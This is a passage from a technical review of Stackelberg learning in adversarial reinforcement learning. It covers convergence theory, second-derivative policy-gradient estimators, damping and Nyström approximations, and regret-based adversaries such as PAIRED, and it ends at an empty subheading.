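- Training starts inside the equilibrium's region of attraction, the set of starting points from which the noise-free updates would reach it.
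- The gradient estimates are correct on average, and the gradients themselves change smoothly.

In one of their simulations, the leader's step size at update k is 1/k and the follower's is 1/k^(2/3). After 1,000 updates the follower's steps are 10 times as large as the leader's, and after a million they are 100 times as large.

Fiez and colleagues also prove a lower bound, for finite training times, on the probability that the follower stays within a chosen distance of r(θ) and the pair stays within a chosen distance of a stable equilibrium, once the parameters are close enough to that equilibrium. Smaller step sizes raise the bound.

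The convergence theorems assume both anticipation and a slower leader, so they cannot show that anticipation was necessary. In a zero-sum game, a sufficiently slow protagonist would converge even with the ordinary gradient, as Fiez and Ratliff later showed. The evidence for anticipation on its own comes from the Jacobian, whose zero block is present at any ratio of learning rates.

The other conditions are hard to check for neural networks and often fail. For example, the follower's matrix has no inverse when the follower is a network of rectified linear units. Practitioners also often keep the ratio of the learning rates fixed. An unbiased estimate of the total gradient is hard to get because the formula multiplies several expectations together.

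The region of attraction is also unknown, and it can determine the outcome. Fiez and colleagues simulated a game in which each of two players picks a position on a circle, wanting to be near a preferred spot and far from the other player. The game has two Nash equilibria and two Stackelberg equilibria, all stable. Both learning rules converged, but which equilibrium they reached depended on the starting positions.

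### When the adversary has its own objective

In a general-sum game, ∂G/∂ψ is zero at the adversary's best response, but ∂J/∂ψ usually is not. The correction term then remains no matter how well the adversary is trained.

Fiez and colleagues give an example from the kind of market that von Stackelberg studied. Two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂ of the same good. The price is 100 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit costs the first firm 5 and the second firm 2. The second firm's best response is (98 − q₁)/2, so it cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the first firm adds. The correction term is q₁/2, the extra profit the first firm makes per added unit because this cut supports the price.

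At the Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader produces 46 and the follower 26. The leader's ordinary gradient there is −23, which its correction term of +23 cancels. A leader that ignored the correction would reduce its output, and the two firms would end at the Nash equilibrium, where they produce about 30.7 and 33.7. The leader's profit is more than 10% higher at the Stackelberg equilibrium than at the Nash equilibrium, and the follower's is about 40% lower.

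Making the follower faster would not produce the same result, because ordinary gradient play in this market comes to rest at the Nash equilibrium whatever the ratio of learning rates. The equivalence between anticipation and a faster adversary therefore holds only in zero-sum games. In general-sum games, anticipation changes both the path of training and its endpoint.

This matters for the policy-gradient method of Huang and colleagues, which applies these learning dynamics to a general-sum game. In that game, the correction term can help the leader even against a fully trained adversary. If the leader outperforms a simultaneous learner, it may be because it reaches a better solution, so better performance alone would not show that cycling had stopped.

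The Jacobian argument also weakens. The correction cancels B exactly only when the adversary's second derivatives are those of −J. With other objectives the protagonist's update still depends on ψ and the parameters can rotate. Fiez and colleagues warn that general-sum dynamics may circle indefinitely, and that a stable point need not be a Stackelberg equilibrium. Both can happen in a small game. Let the protagonist maximise J and the adversary maximise G, where

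J = −θ² + 1.5ψ² and G = 0.5ψ² − θψ.

The protagonist's total gradient is −2θ + 3ψ, and the adversary's gradient is ψ − θ. At equal learning rates the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 0.87i, so the parameters spiral into (0, 0) and stay there. This point is bad for both players. When θ = 0, the adversary's objective G is 0.5ψ², so ψ = 0 is its worst choice. The total gradient formula uses the line ψ = θ as the adversary's response because the slope of G with respect to ψ is zero there. Along that line the protagonist's return is 0.5θ², which is also lowest at θ = 0.

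If the adversary learns exactly twice as fast as the protagonist, the parameters circle (0, 0) forever, and if it learns faster still, they move away. A fast adversary is therefore useful in general-sum games too, but here the benefit is that it climbs G quickly enough to escape points where G is at a minimum. When it is so fast that it always stays at a local best response, the leader is climbing the single function J(θ, r(θ)), so it cannot cycle if the steps are small.

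### Simulations with few parameters

Fiez and colleagues tested the leader's update on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. They made the generator the leader.

In the simplest test, the generator had to learn the covariance matrix of a Gaussian distribution in 3, 9 or 25 dimensions. The generator was linear and the discriminator quadratic, and a penalty on the discriminator's weights made the game general-sum. Simultaneous gradient descent cycled, while the leader's update converged in fewer iterations. The theory for zero-sum games does not cover this case, so the test is some evidence that anticipation can suppress cycling beyond such games.

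Two further tests trained small neural networks, with 32 units per hidden layer, to reproduce a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. With four clusters, both methods produced good samples. Based on the eigenvalues, each appeared to have stopped near a Stackelberg equilibrium that was not a Nash equilibrium. With eight clusters and a higher learning rate, simultaneous training cycled and performed poorly until the learning rate decayed enough to stabilise it, while the leader's update quickly reached a distribution close to the true one.

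The eight-cluster result shows that training with anticipation can remain stable at a learning rate that makes simultaneous training unstable, much as in the worked example. Both methods started from the same rate of 0.0004, so the test does not show whether simultaneous training would have done as well with a lower rate or a faster discriminator.

*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) studies a game that arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, and a critic that estimates the policy's return. The critic is trained to be accurate rather than to harm the actor, but the two still learn from each other's changing outputs.

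In their example, each episode lasts one step. The actor chooses a number θ between −1 and 1 and receives the reward −θ²/5, which is highest at θ = 0. The critic estimates this reward as wθ, where w is its only parameter, and minimises the squared error. The actor maximises the critic's estimate. With ordinary gradients, θ and w circled the solution many times before reaching it. With the actor as leader, they approached it without cycling.

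This is a general-sum game, and the correction matters even when the critic is perfectly trained. For a given nonzero θ, the critic's best response is w = −θ/5, which makes its estimate exact. The actor's ordinary gradient is w, or −θ/5, but the true slope of the reward is −2θ/5. The ordinary gradient is only half the true slope because it ignores how w changes with θ. The total gradient includes that change and equals the true slope.

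The example also falls outside the convergence theorem, which requires the second derivative of the critic's error in w to be invertible at the solution. That derivative is 2θ², which is zero at the solution θ = 0. The example still behaves well because the division by 2θ² cancels out, leaving the actor's total gradient as −w − 0.6θ, but a larger problem may not have this cancellation.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the example with an entropy bonus in the actor's objective, as in the soft actor-critic algorithm. Both updates converged much faster, and most of the difference between them disappeared. In simulated control tasks, adding anticipation also helped soft actor-critic less than it helped two algorithms without the bonus. An entropy bonus gives a player's objective more curvature, which damps rotation even without anticipation. Adversarial training that already includes such a bonus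 may therefore benefit less from a leader.

The two remedies can also be compared on the control tasks. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a leading actor with one critic update per actor update did better than an ordinary actor with 80. On every task where Zheng and colleagues varied the number of critic updates, a leading actor with several critic updates did best. They attribute this to the critic being closer to the best response that the actor's formula assumes.

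### A case with global guarantees

The results described so far apply near an equilibrium. *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald, 2024) proves a stronger result for a restricted class of zero-sum games played over many time steps. At each step the leader acts first, and the follower sees that action before choosing its own. The leader's action may also limit the follower's options.

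In the terms used here, the main assumptions are that the protagonist's worst-case return is concave in θ and that J is convex in ψ. The parameter sets must be convex and bounded, and the rewards and the environment's transitions must be smooth. A concave worst-case return has no local peaks other than the global one, so the starting point does not matter.

Their algorithm has two loops. The inner loop trains the follower against the leader's current policy until it is close to a best response, and the outer loop then moves the leader by one gradient step. This makes the algorithm an extreme version of the faster adversary. The leader's gradient includes a term for its effect on the follower's available actions, but no correction of the kind derived above for the shift in the follower's response. In a zero-sum game, that correction is unnecessary once the follower is near a best response.

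Goktas and colleagues prove that the number of gradient evaluations needed grows roughly as 1/(ε²δ²), where ε and δ are the permitted errors in the leader's and the follower's optimisation. Halving both errors makes training about 16 times as long. If the leader's worst-case loss is strongly convex (its curvature stays above some positive level), the number grows only as 1/(εδ²).

The guarantee applies to the parameters averaged over all of training, so it does not by itself rule out cycling. In the payoff table, for instance, a path that circles the equilibrium forever averages to the equilibrium. The nested algorithm avoids that kind of circling because its outer loop climbs a single concave function, but the theorem does not guarantee that the final policy is as good as the averaged one.

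Goktas and colleagues applied the approach to reach-avoid problems, in which an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles that may move to block it. The Stackelberg policies were safer and reached their targets more reliably than the Nash policies. The order of moves matters in these problems because the leader's action restricts the follower's options. By contrast, most robust reinforcement learning gives the adversary a fixed force limit that does not depend on the protagonist. With such a limit, the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria coincide if J is also concave in θ.

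Neural networks do not satisfy the assumptions. Goktas and colleagues derive sufficient conditions for policies with a much simpler, bilinear form. Without concavity in θ, the outer loop can stop at a local maximum of the worst-case return, and averaging the weights of several good networks can produce one that performs poorly.

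## Computing the leader's gradient from sampled episodes

The total gradient combines four derivatives: the first derivatives of J with respect to θ and ψ, and two second derivatives of the adversary's objective G, one in ψ alone and one in ψ and θ together. In the examples so far, these came from a formula. A physics simulator produces only episodes, so the leader has to estimate all four derivatives from a batch of episodes. Huang and colleagues designed the Stackelberg Policy Gradient algorithm to do this.

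### One iteration of Stackelberg Policy Gradient

The algorithm trains a protagonist, an adversary and an oracle agent, an extra policy whose return estimates V*(ψ), the best achievable return in the adversary's current environment. The adversary maximises

G(θ, ψ) = −αJ(θ, ψ) + (1 − α)V*(ψ),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The protagonist plays M episodes against the adversary, and the oracle plays another M against the same adversary.
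2. The protagonist estimates the derivatives from these episodes and takes a step along the damped total gradient.
3. The adversary estimates the slope of −J from the protagonist's episodes and the slope of V* from the oracle's. It weights them by α and 1 − α and takes an ordinary gradient step.
4. The oracle trains in the adversary's new environment, usually for several updates, until it stops improving.

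The damped total gradient in step 2 is

∂J/∂θ + (∂²G/∂ψ∂θ)ᵀ (−∂²G/∂ψ² + λI)⁻¹ ∂J/∂ψ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the damping constant. With λ = 0 it equals the total gradient.

The algorithm collects one batch of episodes before either player updates, and both players learn from it. The adversary therefore responds to the protagonist's old parameters and doesn't respond to the new ones until the next iteration. The protagonist leads only in the sense that its gradient formula accounts for the adversary's response.

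The oracle's return V* does not depend on θ, so it adds nothing to the mixed derivative, but it does affect ∂²G/∂ψ². The slope of V* can be estimated with the oracle held fixed, because at the optimum the oracle's own adjustment has no first-order effect on its return. The curvature of V*, however, depends on how the oracle adjusts as ψ changes. Suppose an oracle with one parameter ω earns ωψ − ω²/2. With ω fixed, this return has no curvature in ψ. But the best choice is ω = ψ, which makes V* equal to ψ²/2, with a curvature of 1. An estimate that holds the oracle fixed misses this curvature and so understates how far the adversary will move.

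### Second derivatives from scores

Let p(τ) be the probability of an episode τ and R(τ) its return, so that J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. The parameters affect only the probabilities, and the slope of p is p times the slope of log p. This gives

∂J/∂ψ = E[R S_ψ], where S_ψ = Σₜ ∂ log π_ψ(bₜ | sₜ)/∂ψ.

Here bₜ is the adversary's action at step t, and π_ψ(bₜ | sₜ) is the probability that its policy chooses that action in state sₜ. S_ψ is the episode's score, the direction to change ψ to make the episode more likely. The simulator's physics and the protagonist's choices also affect p(τ), but their terms do not contain ψ, so they drop out of the score. The estimate therefore needs no model of the simulator.

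Differentiating again brings in a second score, because the probabilities behind the average also depend on the parameters:

∂²J/∂ψ² = E[R (S_ψ S_ψᵀ + ∂S_ψ/∂ψ)] and ∂²J/∂ψ∂θ = E[R S_ψ S_θᵀ].

*A Homogenization Approach for Gradient-Dominated Stochastic Optimization* (2023) gives an unbiased estimator for a single policy that has the same structure as the first formula. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the mixed derivative between a leader and a follower in the same way, for the joint design of a robot's body and controller.

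Standard policy-gradient software gets these derivatives wrong by default. It usually differentiates a surrogate such as R log p(τ), whose gradient is correct on average, but *DiCE* (2018) shows that differentiating it twice leaves out some terms and gets others wrong. For a leader, log p(τ) splits into one part that contains θ and another that contains ψ, so the surrogate's mixed derivative is exactly zero. The correction term would vanish without any error message, and the leader would train by ordinary policy gradient. *DiCE* provides a single objective that programs can differentiate repeatedly with correct results.

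### Why the estimates are noisy

Suppose the adversary draws a push at each of T steps from a normal distribution with mean ψ and standard deviation 1, and the return is c regardless of the pushes. Every derivative of the expected return with respect to ψ is then zero. Estimates from a single episode have a standard deviation of c√T for the first derivative and √2·cT for the second. For an episode of 1,000 steps, these are about 32c and 1,414c. Reducing the standard deviation to c takes an average over 1,000 episodes for the first derivative and two million for the second.

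Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, leaves the averages unchanged and reduces the noise. In this example it removes all the noise, but real returns vary, so some noise remains. Huang and colleagues note that their estimators can include state-dependent baselines. The original *DiCE* had no way to use baselines for higher derivatives. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) adds such baselines and also lets a learned critic replace sampled returns, which lowers the variance but introduces bias if the critic is inaccurate.

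The estimator also needs fewer episodes if it pairs each reward with only the scores up to that reward's step, since a reward cannot depend on later actions. *Stochastic Dimension-reduced Second-order Methods for Policy Optimization* (2023) describes an unbiased estimator of this kind. If the reward in the example arrives evenly over the episode, this reduces the two million episodes to about 330,000. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) derives an estimator whose bound does not grow with episode length. Both estimators were designed for training one policy, so a leader would still need a matching estimator for the mixed derivative.

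The estimate of the leader's gradient is biased even when the estimates of all four derivatives are unbiased, because the inverse of an unbiased estimate is generally biased. If the true curvature is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the estimated inverse averages 1.33 instead of 1. Adding a damping term λ = 1 to the curvature before inverting brings the average to 0.53, close to the exact damped inverse of 0.5. Damping thus makes the estimate more reliable, but the quantity being estimated is half the true inverse. Using the same episodes for all the factors adds further bias, because their errors are then correlated.

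### Storage and inversion

For an adversary with n parameters, ∂²G/∂ψ² has n² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of n³ operations. A small control network with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,000 parameters, so the matrix has 25 million entries and takes up 100 megabytes in single precision. Inverting it takes roughly 10¹¹ operations per update, which is feasible on a modern processor. With a million parameters, the matrix would take up four terabytes, and inverting it would take roughly 10¹⁸ operations.

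Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the quadratic complexity could be prohibitive for large networks. They mention conjugate gradient and other approximations but leave them to future work.

### What damping changes

Zheng and colleagues interpret damping as calculating the leader's gradient with a mistaken model of the follower's objective. The model includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm of the follower's parameters, which the real objective does not include. The larger λ is, the smaller the follower's predicted response.

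In the quadratic example from the previous section, f = 0.25θ² + θψ + 0.2ψ², damping changes the correction term from −2.5(θ + 0.4ψ) to −(θ + 0.4ψ)/(0.4 + λ). The results below are for equal learning rates.

| Damping λ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 and −0.4 | Converges without rotation |
| 0.1 | −1.27 and −0.63 | Converges without rotation |
| 1 | −0.31 ± 0.84i | Spirals inward |
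| 9.6 | ±0.89i | Circles |
| 20 | 0.03 ± 0.89i | Spirals outward |

The parameters begin to rotate when the damping constant λ reaches about 0.13, and they diverge when it exceeds 9.6. The leader can therefore set λ to more than 20 times the adversary's curvature of 0.4 without divergence, but the parameters will rotate as they converge.

When λ is large, the update resembles LOLA, which anticipates a single gradient step by the opponent. In the definition given by *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), a LOLA protagonist maximises J(θ, ψ + s ∂G/∂ψ), where s is the step size it assumes for the adversary. Its update is

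∂J/∂θ + s (∂²G/∂ψ∂θ)ᵀ ∂J/∂ψ.

This is the damped total gradient with the inverse matrix replaced by the number s. If λ is much larger than the adversary's curvature, the inverse is close to I/λ, so the leader behaves like a LOLA learner with s = 1/λ. As λ grows further, s approaches zero and only the ordinary policy gradient remains.

The function f = θψ has no curvature in the adversary's parameter ψ, so the undamped total gradient does not exist. The damped gradient is ψ − θ/λ. As in the payoff table, updates that use it converge for any positive λ if the steps are small enough, and without rotation if λ is at most 0.5. Too little damping makes convergence slow. At λ = 0.01 the eigenvalues are about −100 and −0.01, so the step size has to stay below about 0.02, and the slower component of the error then shrinks by at most 0.02% per step. At λ = 0.5 both eigenvalues are −1.

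Garrido-Merchán uses the same game to illustrate anticipation. A leader that expects one adversary step of size s maximises θ(ψ − sθ), whose slope in θ is ψ − 2sθ. The LOLA rule gives only ψ − sθ because, by design, it omits the effect of θ on how much the adversary's step harms the protagonist and includes only the effect of θ on the step itself.

Damping leaves the resting points of a zero-sum game unchanged, because ∂J/∂ψ is zero there and the correction vanishes for any λ, but it moves those of a general-sum game. In the two-firm market described earlier, a leader that uses λ = 2 settles at 36.8 units, between its Nash output of about 30.7 and its Stackelberg output of 46. *COLA* (2022) discusses a related problem with LOLA, whose correction can be nonzero at a stable fixed point and so may move learners away from it. For the regret-based adversary of Huang and colleagues, λ therefore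 affects the final policy as well as numerical stability.

Huang and colleagues add λI to guarantee that the matrix has an inverse, but this works only if λ exceeds the magnitude of the matrix's most negative eigenvalue. If G curves upward in some direction with curvature 5, the matrix has an eigenvalue of −5, and λ = 5 makes the regularized matrix singular. A slightly smaller λ produces a very large correction based on the adversary moving towards its worst choice. Sampling noise can produce negative eigenvalues even when the adversary is at a best response.

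Published damping constants are large. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* uses λ = 1 for two poles on carts joined by a spring, 50 to 1,000 for a fencing game and 5,000 for a hopping robot. In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) list 500 for the continuous control tasks of Zheng and colleagues and 10,000 for a generative adversarial network trained by Fiez and colleagues. These values are not directly comparable, because curvature scales in proportion to the rewards. But if λ is much larger than the curvature, an experiment described as a test of the total gradient actually tests LOLA with a small step. Prakash and colleagues also mention earlier work on hyperparameter tuning in which replacing the inverse with the identity matrix worked as well as approximating it by conjugate gradient.

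### Conjugate gradient

The leader never needs the whole inverse. It needs one vector v, the solution of

(−∂²G/∂ψ² + λI) v = ∂J/∂ψ.

Conjugate gradient finds v by improving an estimate step by step. Each iteration multiplies the matrix by a vector, which takes about 1.5 times as much computation as a gradient and does not require storing the matrix. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* uses five iterations, so the leader's update takes about as much computation as 7.5 ordinary gradients. Training takes only about twice as long overall, because most of the time is spent on simulation.

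That method also avoids scores by training a critic Q(s, a, b), which estimates the return from the state and both players' actions, and differentiating through it. This reduces the noise but makes the second derivatives depend on the critic's curvature, which training on returns does not directly constrain. The critic must also have smooth units, because a critic made of rectified linear units is piecewise linear in the actions. Its mixed derivative is then zero almost everywhere, and the correction to the leader's gradient disappears.

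Conjugate gradient assumes that the matrix is positive definite and reasonably well conditioned (its largest and smallest eigenvalues are not too far apart). Stopping early leaves an error in v, on top of the bias from damping. Prakash and colleagues computed v for 100 small neural networks and found that conjugate gradient occasionally made very large errors. They blame conjugate gradient for the instability of earlier leader-follower actor-critic methods.

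### The Nyström approximation

Prakash and colleagues use the Nyström method instead. It picks q of the matrix's n columns at random, builds an approximate matrix from them and inverts only a q × q matrix. The amount of computation is fixed in advance, and the method works with less damping (they use λ = 50).

They applied it to the game between an actor and its critic, with the actor as leader. Over 15 random seeds, their algorithm matched or outperformed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method, on every control task they tried. It also matched or outperformed a version that used conjugate gradient. However, their listed settings give the conjugate-gradient version no damping, so part of the difference may come from damping.

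The method's theory assumes that the follower's objective is strongly convex, which holds for a critic that is linear in its parameters if its features meet a further condition. Choosing columns at random also leaves an error that more training cannot remove. To make this error small, the theorem requires a number of columns proportional to n/ε⁴, where ε is the desired accuracy. For high accuracy, that is more columns than the matrix has, but Prakash and colleagues use only five in practice.

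The approximate matrix is zero in any direction that those five columns do not cover, so its damped inverse there is 1/λ. With thousands of parameters, the update is therefore a LOLA step in all but five directions. Prakash and colleagues also cap the leader's gradient relative to the ordinary gradient, and they reuse the same episodes in two places where an unbiased estimate would need fresh ones.

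The leader's gradient is harder to compute when the follower is an adversary than when it is a critic, because the Nyström formula assumes a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. A critic minimises a squared error, which tends to curve upward around its solution. An adversary's return has no such structure, so its Hessian may have negative eigenvalues.

### Replacing second derivatives with a closed-form response

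*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, July 2026) avoids second derivatives. The follower maximises a return that includes an entropy bonus of weight τ, so its best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the expected return after that action. When the leader's parameters change, the follower's policy therefore changes only through Q. A learner can estimate the derivative of Q in the same way as Q itself, using the derivative of the reward in place of the reward.

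The method needs about 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reduce the average squared gradient of the leader's objective to ε. The best previous method needed about 1/ε³.

The proof assumes that the follower's gradient is small only when its return is close to the global optimum. It also assumes that the follower's matrix of second derivatives has an inverse at the solution, although the algorithm never computes it. The follower's network has to come close to representing the ideal policy. Any shortfall in the network and any error in approximating Q leave an error that more samples do not remove.

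The method doesn't yet fit robust adversarial training. Its leader controls only the follower's reward, as when a company adjusts a reward model for a language model. But a protagonist also changes which states the adversary encounters, so the formula would need another term. The estimated shift in Q also has one component per leader parameter, so a protagonist with 5,000 parameters would need a network with 5,000 outputs.

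### A faster follower without the correction

Dropping the correction and letting the follower learn faster than the leader takes the least computation. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this inside a single agent. The leader is a network that estimates the value of each action, and the follower is an encoder that turns observations into features. The paper's convergence result requires smooth gradients, a weakened form of convexity, and learning rates that both shrink, with the ratio of the leader's to the follower's approaching zero.

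As explained in the previous section, this shortcut is unbiased only in zero-sum games, and the game of Martinez and colleagues is general-sum. The leader minimises the mean squared error of its value estimates, while the follower minimises the variance of the errors. These objectives differ by the square of the average error, so the omitted term is usually nonzero. It is also usually nonzero for a protagonist facing a regret-maximising adversary.

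A faster follower also does not necessarily reduce computation. If an ordinary policy update takes one unit of computation, a leader that uses five conjugate gradient iterations and a follower that takes one step need 8.5 units in total, while an ordinary protagonist and an adversary that takes ten steps need 11.

### Where the experiments depart from the theorems

Huang and colleagues cite the convergence results of Fiez and colleagues in support of their algorithm. Those results assume plain gradient steps and step sizes that shrink over time, with the leader's shrinking faster than the follower's. However, in Huang and colleagues' 2022 experiments, all agents used the same learning rate and Adam, an optimiser that adds momentum and rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients.

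The Jacobian argument for zero-sum games still applies with equal learning rates, because it holds at any ratio of the two rates. However, equal rates remove the reason to expect the adversary to stay close to its best response when the gradients are noisy. In each iteration, the adversary and the protagonist each take one step, while the oracle takes several.

Adam's effect is harder to predict. If Adam only multiplied each parameter's gradient by a fixed positive factor, the leader's update would still not depend on ψ near the equilibrium, and the updates would not rotate. But its factors change during training, and its momentum can make even a single learner overshoot and oscillate. Adam also enlarges small gradients, so the parameters may keep jittering around an equilibrium unless the learning rate falls.

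The theorems don't cover some other parts of the algorithm. The damping constant stays positive, which moves the resting point in a general-sum game. The theorems also assume fixed objectives, but the adversary's objective changes as the oracle improves.

Later work narrows some of these gaps. Prakash and colleagues give the critic a learning rate four times the actor's and update it several times per actor update, but they keep the ratio constant. Martinez and colleagues use learning rates that shrink at the required relative speeds, but they drop the correction term. Neither group trains an adversary. The theorems explain why the update might suppress cycling in Stackelberg Policy Gradient as Huang and colleagues ran it, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

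## Limiting the adversary through its objective

In a zero-sum game, an adversary that moves second still picks the most damaging disturbance available. If that disturbance makes the task impossible, the protagonist has no gradient to learn from, with or without the correction term.

Huang and colleagues limit the adversary by changing its payoff to the objective introduced in the previous section:

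G(θ, ψ) = −αJ(θ, ψ) + (1 − α)V*(ψ).

The first part of the adversary's objective rewards it when the protagonist does badly, and the second when the oracle agent does well. The weighting of the two parts adapts alpha-maxmin utility, a model from economics in which a decision-maker weighs the worst possible case against the best.

### The effect of the weight α

At α = 1 the adversary minimises the protagonist's return, as in the zero-sum game. At α = 0.5 it maximises half the protagonist's regret, which has the same solution as maximising regret itself. At α = 0 its objective doesn't depend on the protagonist, and it selects the environment with the highest achievable return. The mixed derivative ∂²G/∂ψ∂θ and the correction term are then zero, so the leader follows the ordinary policy gradient.

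Suppose the adversary can choose among three environments.

| Environment | Protagonist's return | Oracle's return | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsolvable** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hard** | 2 | 10 | −2 | 4 | 10 |
| **Easy** | 9 | 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 10 |

The adversary picks the unsolvable environment at α = 1 and the hard one at α = 0.5. At α = 0 it is indifferent between hard and easy. It switches from hard to unsolvable as α rises past about 0.83, where 10 − 12α = 0.

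That threshold falls as the protagonist learns. An environment scores higher than the unsolvable one only while α is below V*/(V* + J). If the protagonist's return in the hard environment rises from 2 to 8, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.56. At α = 0.6, an adversary that starts with the hard environment will switch to the unsolvable one once the protagonist earns more than about 6.7 there. Any fixed α above 0.5 carries this risk, because the threshold approaches 0.5 as the protagonist's return approaches the best achievable.

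The value 0.5 is also special because it is the only one at which adding a constant c to both returns in an environment leaves its score unchanged. In general, the score changes by (1 − 2α)c. Suppose both agents always crash in the unsolvable environment and get a return of −20. Its score is 0 at α = 0.5 but 4 at α = 0.6, which is higher than the hard environment's 2.8. With α below 0.5, the score is instead biased toward environments where both agents do well. At α = 0.3, an environment where both agents earn 20 and the protagonist has nothing left to learn scores 8, against 6.4 for the hard one. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains driving software, uses regret for a similar reason, to remove the intrinsic difficulty of a scene. Regret still depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward in an environment doubles the regret.

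### How a leader can exploit the regret objective

With α = 0.5, Huang and colleagues' adversary maximises regret, but their protagonist still maximises its own return. For a simultaneous learner, which treats the adversary as fixed, maximising return is equivalent to minimising regret because V* does not depend on θ. A leader, however, also accounts for which environment the adversary will choose, so it can increase its return by keeping the adversary in a high-return environment.

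In the next example the best achievable return is 10 in environment X and 4 in environment Y.

| | Return in X | Return in Y | Adversary's choice | Return against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy P** | 6 (regret 4) | 1 (regret 3) | X | 6 |
| **Policy Q** | 9 (regret 1) | 2 (regret 2) | Y | 2 |

Policy Q has a higher return than P in both environments. But a leader that maximises its own training return commits to P, because doing badly in X keeps the adversary there. Anticipating the adversary therefore raises the leader's training return but produces a worse policy. A simultaneous learner would move from P to Q, since Q is better in whichever environment it faces.

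The problem arises from the mismatch between the two objectives. If the leader minimised regret instead, the game would be zero-sum in regret, the leader would choose Q, and the correction term would vanish at the adversary's best response. This change would require only the slope of V* with respect to ψ, which the algorithm already estimates for the adversary. It is not known whether gradient training finds policies like P. Heavy damping makes this less likely because it shrinks the correction term, which rewards the leader for steering the adversary.

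### Choosing α automatically

Huang and colleagues also offer an optional rule that sets α during training. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of −J and V* with respect to ψ. The rule picks the α between 0 and 1 that makes the combined gradient αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ as short as possible. It comes from *multiple-gradient descent*, which uses this combination because, among steps of a given length, it gives the largest improvement to whichever objective improves less.

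For two gradients the answer has a closed form:

α* = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) explains that the shortest combination is either one of the two gradients or a vector perpendicular to the line between them. In the perpendicular case, a small step improves both objectives at the same rate. The algorithm then averages α* with its earlier values so the weight changes smoothly.

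The rule gives the longer gradient less weight. If g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular with lengths 3 and 1, then α* is 0.1. This calculation depends only on the lengths and directions of the gradients, not on solvability. *GDOD* (2023) points out that, in practice, the method may pass up a large gain on one objective because the other has little left to gain.

That drawback can keep an adversary from getting stronger. Suppose its only parameter is the strength of a push, and one more unit of force would lower the protagonist's score by 3 points and the oracle's by 1. Regret would rise by 2, so an adversary with α fixed at 0.5 would push harder. The automatic rule sets α* to 0.25, which makes the two parts cancel, and the adversary stops increasing the force. It also stops if the extra force would not affect the oracle at all, since the shortest combination then has length zero. Averaging α only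 delays the stop. Yet this kind of training needs disturbances that hurt the protagonist and leave the task just as solvable.

An adversary with thousands of parameters will seldom face two exactly opposed gradients, so it can usually find a direction that improves both objectives. But the combined gradient is never longer than the shorter of the two. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) notes that when gradients are estimated from samples, the combined direction is generally biased even if each estimate is unbiased. It also describes an earlier remedy that increases the batch size at every iteration. A changing α also changes the game during training, so the players have no fixed equilibrium to converge to. Still, in Huang and colleagues' tests, the rule did about as well as the best fixed values of α.

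### Regret before the Stackelberg formulation

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) had already used regret to limit an adversary in a simultaneous game, with an algorithm called PAIRED. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an adversary learns to set them. A third learner, the antagonist, stands in for the oracle agent. The adversary and the antagonist both maximise the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The antagonist and the protagonist get the same score in an unsolvable maze, so the adversary gains nothing from creating one.

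If faster solutions earn a higher reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest task that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist learns the easy tasks, the adversary has to find harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three learners reach a Nash equilibrium, and the adversary and antagonist together play a best response, the protagonist's policy minimises its maximum regret. They also gave conditions under which such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible:

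- Every successful outcome pays more than every failure, and the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread of rewards within either.
- Some single policy succeeds in every solvable environment.

The policy in the second condition never has a regret larger than the spread of returns within a group, whereas failing a solvable task gives a regret of at least the gap between the two groups. Mazes with a reward for reaching the goal fit these conditions. A walking robot rewarded for each metre it covers may not, because its returns need not fall into two separate groups.

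PAIRED's protagonist reached the goal in 40% of trials on a human-designed labyrinth, compared with 10% for a protagonist trained with a zero-sum adversary and 0% for one trained on random mazes. In a second test, an adversary applied torques to the joints of a hopping robot, and the adversary's strength rose over 300 iterations from a tenth of the robot's to equal it. The zero-sum adversary then drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable. Neither PAIRED's protagonist nor the zero-sum one computed a correction term, so the difference came from the adversary's objective.

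#### Later findings on regret

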